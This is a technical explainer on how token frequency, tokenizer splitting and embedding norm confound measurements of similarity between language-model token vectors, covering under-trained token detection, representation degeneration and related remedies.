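# Token frequency, subword splitting and vector norm as confounds in representation similarity

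## What token similarity measures, and what can mislead it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens and represents each token as a vector, a list of often a few thousand numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Researchers can measure the distance or angle between vectors to find which tokens are close together. Nearby tokens often seem related in meaning, such as a noun and its plural or a verb and its synonyms. This makes it easy to conclude that the tokens are close because they mean similar things.

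That sentence combines a measurement with an explanation. Anyone with the model's weights can check that the tokens are close, but explaining why is harder. They may be close because they share a meaning, because they occurred about equally often in training, because the tokenizer split them in the same way, or because their vectors have similar lengths.

Shared meaning is still a plausible explanation for token similarity. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect it. Under the paper's assumptions, the Euclidean distance between two token embeddings tracks how little the tokens' contexts overlap according to the model, and this comes closer to the overlap in real text as the model's predictions improve. The strength of this guarantee depends on the prediction error and on token frequency. Even in this theory, closeness reflects shared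 meaning only through shared context, so "hot" and "cold" can be close because they appear in much the same sentences. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) provides evidence from a real model by comparing distances in Pythia 12B, an open model, with human ratings of word pairs. The correlation was 0.56 for pairs rated on similarity, such as "car" and "truck", and 0.21 for pairs rated on looser relatedness, such as "car" and "road".

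Applied work often assumes that tokens with similar vectors have similar meanings. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), a privacy paper, defines an embedding as a vector that captures a token's semantics, then takes the tokens at the smallest cosine distance as its neighbours. It also notes that a piece of a word is not a full linguistic unit, which makes the definition hard to apply to much of any vocabulary.

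### How a tokenizer cuts text

A tokenizer turns text into tokens before the model receives it. A token is an entry in the model's vocabulary, which can be a whole word, part of a word, a symbol or a run of spaces. The usual method for building the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *SuperBPE* (2025) describes step by step. A first pass splits a sample of text into chunks, normally at whitespace, and no token may cross a chunk boundary. The algorithm then breaks the chunks into bytes, which form the starting vocabulary. It counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, updates the counts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size.

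A string gets its own token because it is common, regardless of its meaning, so frequent words stay whole while less common ones are split into fragments, as *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) notes in its work on legal and financial text. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) found that with a vocabulary of 24,000 entries, over 95% of the 2,500 most frequent words already had their own token. These words made up about three quarters of the text. Expanding the vocabulary to 196,000 entries gave them almost no further benefit, but added rare tokens and made the distribution of token counts more uneven.

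A large share of vocabulary entries are fragments. Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, use the same vocabulary of 50,688 entries. Papadimitriou and Prince count about 28,000 of these as full words or beginnings of words. The rest are continuations that appear only after another piece. They sensibly limited their analysis to full words, but this leaves open what the geometry of the fragments looks like.

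### Input embeddings, output embeddings and contextual vectors

"The vector of a token" can mean different things. The input embedding is the token's row in a learned matrix. The model looks up this row and passes it to the first layer. The output embedding, also called the unembedding, is used after the last layer to score the token as the next one. The score is the dot product of the output embedding and the model's final vector for the current position.

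Some models use a single matrix for both input and output, which is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, report that the Qwen3 family ties its embeddings in models of up to 4 billion parameters and uses two matrices from 8 billion upwards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 also use two. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in the input and output matrices of the same model. On average, the two lists shared 61% of their tokens in Pythia-2.8B, 46% in OLMo-1B and 37% in Qwen3-8B. They also found that a tied matrix resembled an output matrix more than an input one. The tied version of OLMo-1B shared 73% of its neighbours with the untied version's output matrix and 50% with its input matrix. A grouping of tokens in a tied model may therefore reflect how the model predicts tokens more than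 how it represents them as input.

Both kinds of embedding stay fixed once training ends, so "bank" has the same input embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A contextual vector is computed by the model at some layer for one occurrence of a word, and it varies with the surrounding text. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) describes a word in such a model as a cloud of points, where older methods had a single point. To reduce the cloud to one vector, a researcher has to choose a layer, a sample of sentences and a way of averaging. If the tokenizer splits the word, the researcher also has to choose how to combine the fragments.

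### Dot product, distance, cosine and the neighbour list

For two vectors a and b with d components each, the dot product is a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d. The norm ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector, √(a · a). Euclidean distance is the length of the difference, ‖a − b‖. Cosine similarity divides the norms out:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for identical ones. A neighbour list contains the k vectors closest to a given vector under a stated measure, and the words "under a stated measure" matter. Take the vector q = (2, 0) and look for its nearest neighbour among A, B and C:

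| Candidate | Norm | Dot product with q | Distance to q | Cosine with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B = (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| C = (4, 3) | 5.00 | 8 | 3.61 | 0.80 |

Cosine ranks A first because A points in exactly the same direction as q. Euclidean distance ranks B first. The dot product ranks C first because C is long, even though it points furthest away from q. These rankings can disagree only when the vectors differ in norm. If every vector had norm 1, the right-hand side of the identity ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) would be 2 − 2cos(a, b), and all three measures would rank the candidates alike. The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference in practice. Papadimitriou and Prince used a different distance, which compares the rank order of the components, and got nearly identical results when they repeated their semantic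 tests with cosine and Euclidean distance.

A list of a token's k nearest neighbours always has k members, however far away they are. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew 4,096 tokens at random from each of eight models and computed the cosine between each token's input embedding and those of the rest of the vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, 99.9% of pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, and the nearest neighbour had a cosine of 0.23 on average. A token in that model has on average fewer than one neighbour with a cosine above 0.3, so a list of its ten nearest neighbours consists mostly of tokens at nearly right angles to it. In Moonlight-16B, the nearest neighbour averaged 0.49 and about twelve tokens had a cosine above 0.3, so a cosine of 0.35 would be much less unusual there than in Qwen3-8B.

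Most token embeddings are nearly perpendicular to each other, which is roughly what chance would produce. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that training largely preserves this in the embedding matrix, with tied models as a possible exception. However, the vectors that a transformer computes in its layers are often anisotropic, meaning that they lie in a narrow cone of directions. Even unrelated content then has a high cosine similarity, so zero is the wrong baseline for "unrelated".

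### Zipf's law, and entries against occurrences

Zipf's law is the empirical finding that a word's frequency in human languages is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. In large English corpora, about one word in 17 is "the" and about one in 29 million is "isotropy", according to *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024). A model trained on such text would therefore process "the" about 1.7 million times for each occurrence of "isotropy". Each occurrence is an opportunity to adjust the word's vector. Rare tokens get so few of these opportunities that their vectors can end up near one another because they are undertrained.

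A vocabulary has one entry each for "the" and "isotropy", which hides how much more often "the" occurs. Linguists call the different words in a text types and each occurrence of a word a token. Yokoi and colleagues' example, "perform natural language processing in a natural way", has eight tokens but seven types, since "natural" occurs twice. Machine learning researchers often call a vocabulary entry a token, so using "entry" for a type and "occurrence" for a linguist's token avoids confusion.

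The distinction matters whenever someone takes an average or draws a random sample. Yokoi and colleagues drew fifty words uniformly from a vocabulary and got "scintillation", "rubato", "skookum" and other rare words. Fifty words drawn from running text included "the" four times, along with "of", "for" and "his". They propose weighting each word's vector by its frequency when computing means and variances. "A random pair of tokens" is therefore ambiguous. It usually means two random vocabulary entries, which are nearly always both rare. Jia and colleagues' figures likewise describe the vocabulary, most of which is seldom used, and could look quite different if one sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency in text.

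### How the confounds hang together

A confound is a variable that correlates with the supposed cause and independently affects the measured outcome, so an effect due partly or wholly to the confound is attributed to the cause. Suppose someone finds that thirty names of chemical compounds have a higher average cosine similarity than thirty words drawn from running text, and concludes that the model groups chemicals. Compound names are also rare, and the tokenizer will have split most of them into fragments. If rare, fragmented words lie close together regardless of meaning, thirty names of obscure villages would have given the same result.

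Frequency, splitting and norm are related, so they can't be dealt with one at a time. BPE makes splitting depend on frequency by construction. But the same fragment can appear in many words, so a rare word can consist entirely of common tokens, and its frequency then differs from that of its pieces. Splitting also affects norm, because averaging several fragment vectors that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than the typical fragment vector.

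Norm usually varies with frequency too, but the direction differs between models. Yokoi and colleagues attribute the direction to the training objective. Models trained on ordinary next-word prediction tend to give frequent words longer vectors, while word2vec's negative-sampling method gives longer vectors to rare and informative words. The input and output embeddings of a single model can also differ. Lopardo and colleagues found that early in OLMo-1B's training, the norms of the input embeddings were still close to their initial range of 0.8–1.0, while those of the output embeddings rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then declined. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026), which studies a diffusion language model (one that produces text by refining a noisy draft), found essentially flat norms across four orders of magnitude of frequency rank. Anyone correcting for the link between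 norm and frequency therefore has to measure it first in the matrix they are using.

Frequency also affects how much a token's vector moves during training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked input embeddings across training checkpoints and measured each token's average distance from its own mean position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked words, the correlation was weak, and in one model size it was slightly positive.

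Frequency, splitting and norm are hard to disentangle because they all correlate with meaning. Function words such as "the" and "of" are frequent, unsplit and grammatical, while technical terms are rare, often split and related in subject. Papadimitriou and Prince found that function words settled into their final positions sooner than content words, but they could not tell whether frequency or function was responsible. The word pairs they list as drawing closest late in training are similarly ambiguous, because they are rare technical nouns and their plurals, which are alike in meaning, spelling and frequency. Bernas and colleagues warn that people may read meaning into geometry that largely reflects syntax and frequency. Conversely, a correction that removes everything associated with frequency will also remove some meaning.

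### The bias has no fixed direction

Papadimitriou and Prince found that the input embeddings of words with similar frequency rank moved closer together throughout training. This applies to a pair of rare words as much as to a pair of common ones, so it only partly supports a rule such as "frequent tokens look too similar".

The rule can fail in contextual vectors. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that the more frequent a word was in BERT's training data, the lower the cosine between two of its occurrences, even when human judges had marked both as having the same meaning. The effect also held between different words, where frequency explained 6% of the variation, compared with 12% for occurrences of the same word. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023)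 reports the same decline in another version of BERT. Rare words are more often split into subwords, and *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that pairs of split words generally had higher similarity than pairs involving a whole word, in BERT and other models. If either group looks too similar in these vectors, it is the rare words, so a correction that pushed frequent words further apart would make the error worse.

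## Recording each token's frequency, segmentation and norm

The bias can run in either direction, so correcting for it starts with knowing each token's frequency, how the tokenizer split it and the norm of its vector. A researcher can record these in a table with one row per token and one column per covariate, meaning a property that could affect the result but isn't what the researcher is studying. Filling in the table before computing any similarities also makes it harder to drop inconvenient tokens after seeing the neighbour lists.

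| Column | What to record | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Raw count, log count and rank, with the name of the corpus | Tokens are close because they are about equally common |
| Form | Whole word or fragment, leading space, capitals, script, length in characters | Tokens are close because they look alike |
| Pieces | For a word: the number of tokens in it and the count of each | Words are close because the tokenizer split them alike |
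| Norm | Length of the input embedding and of the output embedding, and whether the model ties them | Vector length is driving the ranking |
| Training status | Special, unreachable or under-trained | Tokens are close because the model hardly learned them |

### Counting tokens

The best way to estimate token frequency is to run the model's tokenizer over the model's training data and count how often each token occurs. This is possible for Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published the training corpora (the Pile and Dolma).

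Counting how often a token's characters appear in the text gives a different number from counting how often the tokenizer produces that token. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024), which proposes a way of pruning vocabularies, uses the example of "entucky". Those letters occur every time someone writes "Kentucky", but the tokenizer almost never produces "entucky" on its own because it has a token for the whole name.

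A word's count can also differ from the counts of its fragments. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) show a tokenizer splitting "corruptions" into " cor" and "ruptions" in *LiteToken*. A researcher studying the token " cor" needs that token's count, while one studying the word "corruptions" with a vector averaged from its pieces needs the counts of both the word and each piece.

Raw counts are awkward to compare because a few tokens account for so much of the text. Papadimitriou and Prince counted words in C4, a large web corpus, and measured the distance between words both as the difference in raw count and as the difference in rank. The most frequent word and the third most frequent were 2.3 billion apart by count and 2 apart by rank. During training, the embeddings steadily grouped more by rank, but the match between their distances and the raw-count distances rose and fell.

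Logarithms deal with the same problem by turning ratios into differences, so going from 10 to 100 occurrences is as big a step as going from 1 million to 10 million. A plain rank difference treats every gap between adjacent ranks as equal, even though, if Zipf's law held exactly, the count would halve between ranks 1 and 2 but fall by only 0.0025% between ranks 40,001 and 40,002. Log counts therefore seem the better default, but Papadimitriou and Prince didn't test them, so it's worth recording both ranks and log counts. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so tokens that never occur in the sample need their own label, or a small constant must be added to every count.

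Counts from a sample are also noisy. If occurrences were independent, a count of n would have a relative error of about 1/√n, which is 10% for a count of 100 and 50% for a count of 4. The error is larger in real text, because a rare name tends to recur within a document. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, streamed text until they had seen at least 70% of each model's vocabulary, then kept only the most frequent 70%. This took about 3 million tokens for Pythia and about 200 million for Llama. The rarest tokens they kept may have appeared only once or a few times. Counts that low are good enough for fitting a trend across the vocabulary, which was their aim, but too noisy to place a particular rare token in a frequency band (a group of tokens with counts in the same range).

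### Proxy corpora

Most developers don't release their training data, so researchers count tokens in an open corpus instead. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) does this, as do Liu and colleagues, who used a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts for every model. Counting more text reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error that arises when the open corpus has a different mix of subjects, languages or code from the training data.

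Models that share a tokenizer can still differ a lot in which tokens they rarely saw, because their training data differs. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for tokens that models had barely seen in training. They confirmed 14 in Pythia 6.7B and 175 in OLMo v1.7 7B. Both models use a tokenizer built from the Pile, but only Pythia was trained on the Pile. Counts from the Pile would probably overstate how often OLMo saw some of these tokens.

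These errors are particularly bad for claims about meaning because they affect whole topics at once. If the proxy contains little code, it will understate the frequency of nearly all programming terms. A researcher who uses its counts to match these terms with other words of equal frequency will end up comparing them with rarer words, and might mistake the difference for a semantic grouping. One quick check is to count tokens in two dissimilar corpora, such as web text and code, and see which ones change frequency band.

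### Token ID and merge order

A BPE tokenizer normally numbers tokens in the order it created them, and each merge joins the most frequent pair at that point. A low token ID therefore suggests a frequent token, so someone without a corpus could sort tokens by ID to approximate their frequency order.

A token can be frequent when the tokenizer creates it and rare afterwards. Qwen's vocabulary contains " includ", which was useful until later merges produced " include", " including" and " includes". Sun and colleagues found that leftovers like this make up about 10% of the vocabulary in some widely used tokenizers. A Chinese idiom meaning "confusing", 莫名其妙, has ID 115135 in Qwen's vocabulary. ID 115134 is its first three characters, which never occur alone in Chinese, so this token is rarer than the idiom's even though their adjacent IDs suggest similar frequencies.

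Sun and colleagues identify leftovers with the ratio

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is how often the token appears in the final tokenized text and F₂ is how often it has disappeared into longer tokens. A token that appears 10 times by itself and 990 times inside longer tokens has a ratio of 0.01. A low ratio isn't enough to call something a leftover, since useful pieces such as "re" have one too. They therefore also measure how predictable the neighbouring tokens are: only a few endings can follow "includ", but a great many can follow "re".

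Token IDs also reflect the tokenizer's training sample, which may be quite unlike the model's. In the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code model, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document that repeats a garbled "lorem ipsum" string. Developers also add tokens by hand or extend an existing vocabulary. Llama 3, for example, adds 28,000 tokens to a vocabulary inherited from OpenAI. Added tokens normally get the highest IDs, however common they are. Merge order and ID order can also differ. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which uses merge lists to learn about a tokenizer's training data, found that Gemma's first 1,395 merges only join runs of line breaks, tabs and spaces. These merges look hand-placed and don't follow the order of the IDs.

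Token IDs can't replace even a modest proxy count of token frequency, though they may be good enough for a rough first sort within the part of a vocabulary that came from a single BPE run.

### Predicting frequency from the embeddings

The embeddings themselves contain a good deal of information about frequency, and a linear regression can extract it. For each token i with embedding wᵢ and count nᵢ, the regression looks for one vector d and one constant b, shared by all tokens, that make

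wᵢ · d + b ≈ log nᵢ

as accurate as possible. The vector d is then a direction in the embedding space along which tokens run from rare to common.

One way to do this is to rotate the embedding matrix onto its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. A separate regression tests each component for a relationship with log frequency, and a final regression uses only the components that pass a strict significance threshold. In eighteen open models and variants of up to 70 billion parameters, with counts from the web corpus OpenWebText, the final regression's predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.9 with log frequency. The method works for both input and output embeddings, and sometimes works better for input embeddings.

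The weakest correlations come from CodeGemma, a family of code models, probably because OpenWebText resembles their training data less. If so, the problem is the proxy, not the regression. Two small character-level models trained on Shakespeare can be checked against true training counts, and they produce the highest correlation of all. This supports the idea that the regression recovers training frequency, but a character-level vocabulary has only a few dozen entries and is much easier to fit than one with 50,000.

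Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that training creates this direction. They fitted log frequency to the output embeddings of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, and a single direction reproduced the token distribution closely in every family. At the start of Pythia's training, the fit was hardly better than assuming all tokens were equally likely, but it became close within a few thousand steps. Larger untrained models fit slightly better than smaller ones because the regression had more coefficients, so a matrix of random vectors is a useful baseline for this regression. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) had already found a similar log-linear relationship that appeared very early in training.

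When the training data is secret, it is safer to use the regression's predictions to check the proxy counts than to replace them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method to predict how often a term occurred in pretraining from the quality of the model's linear representations, with low error even on a different model with different training data. Such estimates are useful for learning about hidden training data, but they make poor controls in a test of the same representations. The regression may draw on components that also encode meaning, so controlling for its predictions could remove the effect under test. If a token's count is far from its prediction, the proxy corpus may misrepresent the token's frequency, or the model may hardly have trained on the token.

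### Form and number of pieces

A tokenizer normally treats "bank", " bank", "Bank" and " BANK" as different strings, and any of them may be one token or several. A leading space usually shows that a token begins a word, but the token may be only part of that word, as with " includ". Some tokens, such as "perform", can be a whole word or the start of a longer one, so the share of occurrences in which the token is a whole word is more informative than a yes-or-no label.

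These details matter because a group of tokens that look alike can easily be mistaken for a group with similar meanings. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists the tokens that score highest along the main directions of a model's output matrix. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of the tightest groups consisted mostly of Korean characters, which shared a script but little meaning. In GPT-OSS-120B, Miyashita describes one group as formal specification vocabulary, with examples such as "INTERNAL", "VALID", "RESULT", "REQUIRED", "CURRENT" and "OPTION". The label seems to fit, but these tokens are also all in capitals. With a column for capitals, a researcher could check whether "internal" and "valid" belong to the group too. If they don't, the label is too broad because the group depends on capitalization as well as meaning.

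### Norm

The table should list input and output embedding norms separately, since they can relate to frequency differently within one model. A tied model has only one norm per token, which probably behaves like an output norm. In the tied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found the same rise and fall in norm with frequency as in the untied version's output matrix. Recording each norm's percentile within its matrix also helps, because the overall scale differs between models.

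### Finding under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens don't belong in the comparison. They appeared so rarely in training that their vectors were hardly learned from their own use, so their neighbours are poor evidence of what they mean. Land and Bartolo find these tokens by inspecting the tokenizer, then the weights, then the model's behaviour.

The tokenizer check sets aside tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes, and control tokens that developers define by hand, such as one marking the start of a text. It converts each remaining token to text, tokenizes that text again, and marks the token as unreachable if it doesn't come back. The result depends on the version of the tokenizer software. In OLMo, the test marked over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks as unreachable, but many of them had occurred in training. This mismatch arose partly because the software had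 since changed.

In an untied model, the norm of the input embedding is the most convenient sign in the weights that a token rarely or never appeared in training. A token that never appears in the input gets no updates from the prediction task. Its vector shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, which reduces the weights slightly at each step. Otherwise it stays near its initial value, which is typically small.

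Tied models need a different method, because training updates every output embedding at every step, including those of tokens absent from the text. These updates push tokens that are never the correct next token in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and measure each token's cosine distance from that average. A small distance suggests that the token was rarely or never seen in training.

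They then take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test each with three repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to output a normal token. If the highest probability the model gives the token is below 1%, they count it as confirmed. For OLMo v1.7, where true training counts were available, the indicators computed from the weights correlated strongly with those counts across ten orders of magnitude. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and 175 of these were among the 993 tokens in the top 2%.

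| Model | Vocabulary | Tied | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | Yes | 49 / 999 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | No | 14 / 993 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | No | 20 / 639 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | No | 556 / 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | No | 2,450 / 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Yes | 3,161 / 5,117 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | Yes | 800 / 5,117 |

The confirmed tokens usually make up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, although the share is higher in Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2B. The two Gemma models differ, so a list of bad tokens made for one model won't necessarily suit another with the same vocabulary. In Qwen1.5 32B, over 80% of the tested candidates were confirmed, so there may well be more bad tokens below the 2% cut-off.

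The method has some limitations. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so its input norms didn't reveal under-trained tokens and Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings. A token that appears only in inputs, such as a marker for the start of a text, can fail the prompt test despite being well trained. Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold is also strict, so a token that passes may still be poorly learned. Recording the indicator's value is therefore better than recording just a yes or no. Newer methods have been tested less. Miyashita proposes a score based on the output matrix alone and reports that it recovers one well-known faulty token in GPT-OSS-120B.

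In a study of similarity, these checks help decide which tokens to leave out or report separately, especially as junk tokens can turn up in many neighbour lists. Miyashita's analysis of Gemma-2-2B shows what can happen without them. Its tightest group of twenty tokens has an average pairwise cosine of 0.88 and consists mainly of words spelled with the long s (ſ), which printers gave up around 1800. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training data contained a large volume of old books. But Land and Bartolo found many tokens with this letter among the under-trained ones in the first generation of Gemma, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The tokens could be close together because the training data contained many old books or because it contained very few of these spellings. Running the prompt test on those twenty tokens would help distinguish between the two explanations.

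## Why rare tokens end up close together

Land and Bartolo's check for tied models works because tokens that are never the correct next token end up with vectors that point in much the same direction. The training objective causes this regardless of what the tokens mean, and it affects rare tokens as well as unused ones.

### The gradient for an output embedding

To predict the next token, a model computes a context vector h for the current position and takes its dot product with every output embedding wᵢ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

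pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

If the token that actually comes next is t, the loss is −log pₜ, which equals −wₜ · h + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h). Differentiating the first term with respect to wᵢ gives −h for the target and zero for every other token. Differentiating the second gives pᵢh for all of them. The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − 1)h if i is the target, and pᵢh otherwise.

Each gradient step moves the target's embedding towards h and moves every other embedding away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the target. With a learning rate of 1, the target's embedding moves by +0.3h, and the others move by −0.2h and −0.1h. Both non-target embeddings move in the same direction, which researchers call the common enemy effect.

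A rare token is a wrong answer at almost every position. Early in training, the model gives each of the V tokens a probability of about 1/V, so the average gradient for token i is roughly

(1/V) h̄ − fᵢ h̄ᵢ

where h̄ is the average context vector, fᵢ is the share of positions at which i is the target, and h̄ᵢ is the average context vector at those positions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the push away from h̄ has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. A token that occurs once in 100 million has a pull of only 10⁻⁸ towards its own contexts, so the push is 2,000 times stronger. Any other token this rare gets almost the same push. For a token that makes up 1% of the text, the pull is 500 times stronger than the push.

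The push is proportional to pᵢ, so it weakens as the model learns which tokens are rare. Context vectors usually have a direction in common, so h̄ is not zero and the push does not average out. A rare token's embedding therefore acquires a component pointing the other way, which keeps its score low in nearly every context. Because the scores are log probabilities up to a constant, a token ten times rarer needs a score about 2.3 lower. This would explain why Liu and colleagues could reproduce the token distribution from a single direction in the output matrix.

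### How a shared part raises cosine similarity

Suppose two embeddings each consist of a shared part of length s and an individual part of length e, and the two individual parts are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. The dot product is then s², because only the shared parts contribute to it. Each vector has a norm of √(s² + e²), so

cos = s² / (s² + e²)

Two tokens that appear in the same contexts can be pushed in the same direction during training. If this gives their vectors a shared component of length s, and each vector also has its own component of length e, with all three components orthogonal, their cosine is 0.90 when s = 3 and e = 1, and 0.10 when s = 1 and e = 3. The cosine can therefore be high even when the tokens have nothing else in common.

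If the individual parts have a cosine of c with each other, the overall cosine is (s² + ce²) / (s² + e²). With s = 3 and e = 1, raising c from 0 to 0.5 raises the overall cosine only from 0.90 to 0.95. Real similarity still affects the overall cosine, but only within a narrow range at the top of the scale.

The shared part changes the order of the neighbours when it is large in rare tokens but not in frequent ones. If every token had the same s and e, the order would stay the same. For example, a rare token might have s = 3 and e = 1, while a frequent synonym of the same norm has no shared part. If the synonym has a cosine of 0.8 with the rare token's individual part, the cosine between the two full vectors is only 0.25. An unrelated rare token with the same shared part has a cosine of 0.90 with the first rare token, so it ranks above the synonym.

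The formula also gives an estimate of the average cosine across a whole embedding matrix. If the individual parts cancel out on average, the mean embedding is the shared part, and the average cosine is about the square of the ratio of the mean embedding's norm to the average embedding norm. In RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, that ratio is 0.58, which predicts an average cosine of 0.34, compared with a measured average of 0.33.

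### Representation degeneration

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, described this problem in a transformer that translates English into German and ties its input and output embeddings. Almost every pair of words had a positive cosine, and a two-dimensional plot showed the embeddings in a narrow cone, whereas word2vec embeddings were spread around the origin. Gao and colleagues attributed this to the training of infrequent words, and began their analysis with a word that never appears.

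Gao and colleagues call v a uniformly negative direction if v · h is below zero for every context vector h. Moving an unseen word's embedding along v lowers the word's probability in every context, so the loss keeps falling however far the embedding moves. They proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the context vectors, the smallest convex region containing them all, excludes the origin.

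They argue that layer normalization nearly always makes this true. It rescales the components of a context vector to have mean 0 and variance 1, multiplies component k by a learned gain gₖ and adds a learned bias bₖ. The direction with components 1/gₖ then has the same dot product, Σ bₖ/gₖ, with every normalized context vector, because the rescaled components add up to zero. Unless that sum is exactly zero, either this direction or its opposite has a negative dot product with all of them.

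The argument is correct, but the push along that direction is weak if the sum is close to zero. The proof also doesn't cover Llama and many other recent models, which use RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that normally has no bias. These models can still have an average context vector well away from zero, which is enough to give rare tokens a shared push.

For words that do appear occasionally, Gao and colleagues split the training loss into sentences with the word, a share ε of the total, and sentences without it. They hold all other parameters fixed and compare the best embedding for the full loss with the best one for the sentences without the word. The squared distance between them is at most

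4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

provided that ε is below α/(α + β). Here α is a lower limit on how sharply the loss without the word curves, while B and β limit the size and downward curvature of the loss on the remaining sentences. If all three equal 1, the bound is 0.041 for ε = 0.01 and 0.004 for ε = 0.001. Two rare words are both absent from nearly all the same sentences, so their best embeddings should be close to each other. The bound needs α to be positive, which in practice takes some penalty on long vectors. Otherwise the best embedding for the sentences without the word can be infinitely far away.

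Gao and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding the average cosine between embeddings to the loss. This spread the embeddings out and raised the base model's translation score from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty doesn't rule out degeneration under certain conditions.

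The cone is partly an effect of plotting. Points spread evenly over a sphere look like a cone when the sphere lies away from the origin and is plotted from there. In the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models, most of the unevenness is a shift away from the origin, and it largely disappears after subtracting the mean embedding. The embeddings have moved in a shared direction more than they have collapsed. The direction of the push also changes between training steps because h changes, so the drift doesn't require a single direction that stays negative throughout training.

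The drift is directly visible in BERT, whose vocabulary contains 994 placeholder tokens that never appeared as inputs or targets in pretraining and so got only the push. Their average cosine similarity is 0.63 with tokens near the end of the vocabulary, which are mostly rare, but 0.27 with a group of common tokens. The placeholders have no meaning to share with the rare tokens, so this closeness must come from training.

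### Freezing and gating rare tokens

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether rare tokens also cause the problem for the rest of the vocabulary. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, and divided the vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30% of tokens), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. In plots of early training, the rare group separated from the others first.

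They then trained the model again with the rare embeddings frozen at their random starting values. They measured how evenly the embeddings were spread with a score from 0 to 1. For a direction c, let Z(c) be the sum of exp(c · wᵢ) over all token embeddings wᵢ. The score is the smallest value of Z divided by the largest across a set of test directions taken from the embedding matrix, so 1 means an even spread. Freezing raised the score for the whole vocabulary from 0.29 to 0.74. The rare group's score was bound to rise, since random vectors are evenly spread, but the frequent group's score also rose from 0.43 to 0.84, even though its embeddings were still training.

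When Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare tokens partway through training, the rare group's score dropped steeply. The frequent group's score then also fell, and the average cosine between the two groups rose. The gradient for one output embedding doesn't directly contain any other token's embedding, so rare embeddings can influence frequent ones only through the probabilities and context vectors.

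Yu and colleagues then split the gradient for a rare token into a pull towards contexts where it is the target, a push away from contexts where a more common token is the target, and a push away from contexts where another rare token is. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times higher with the push from common tokens' contexts switched on than with it off. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Switching off only the push from other rare tokens' contexts made far less difference, raising the evenness score only from 0.29 to 0.32.

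Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, multiplies the push on a rare token by the token's recent average count per training step. A token counted as rare only if that average was below a threshold, which was at most 0.05, so gating removed at least 95% of the push from common tokens' contexts. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Medium, gating raised the evenness score from 0.38 to 0.81 and cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

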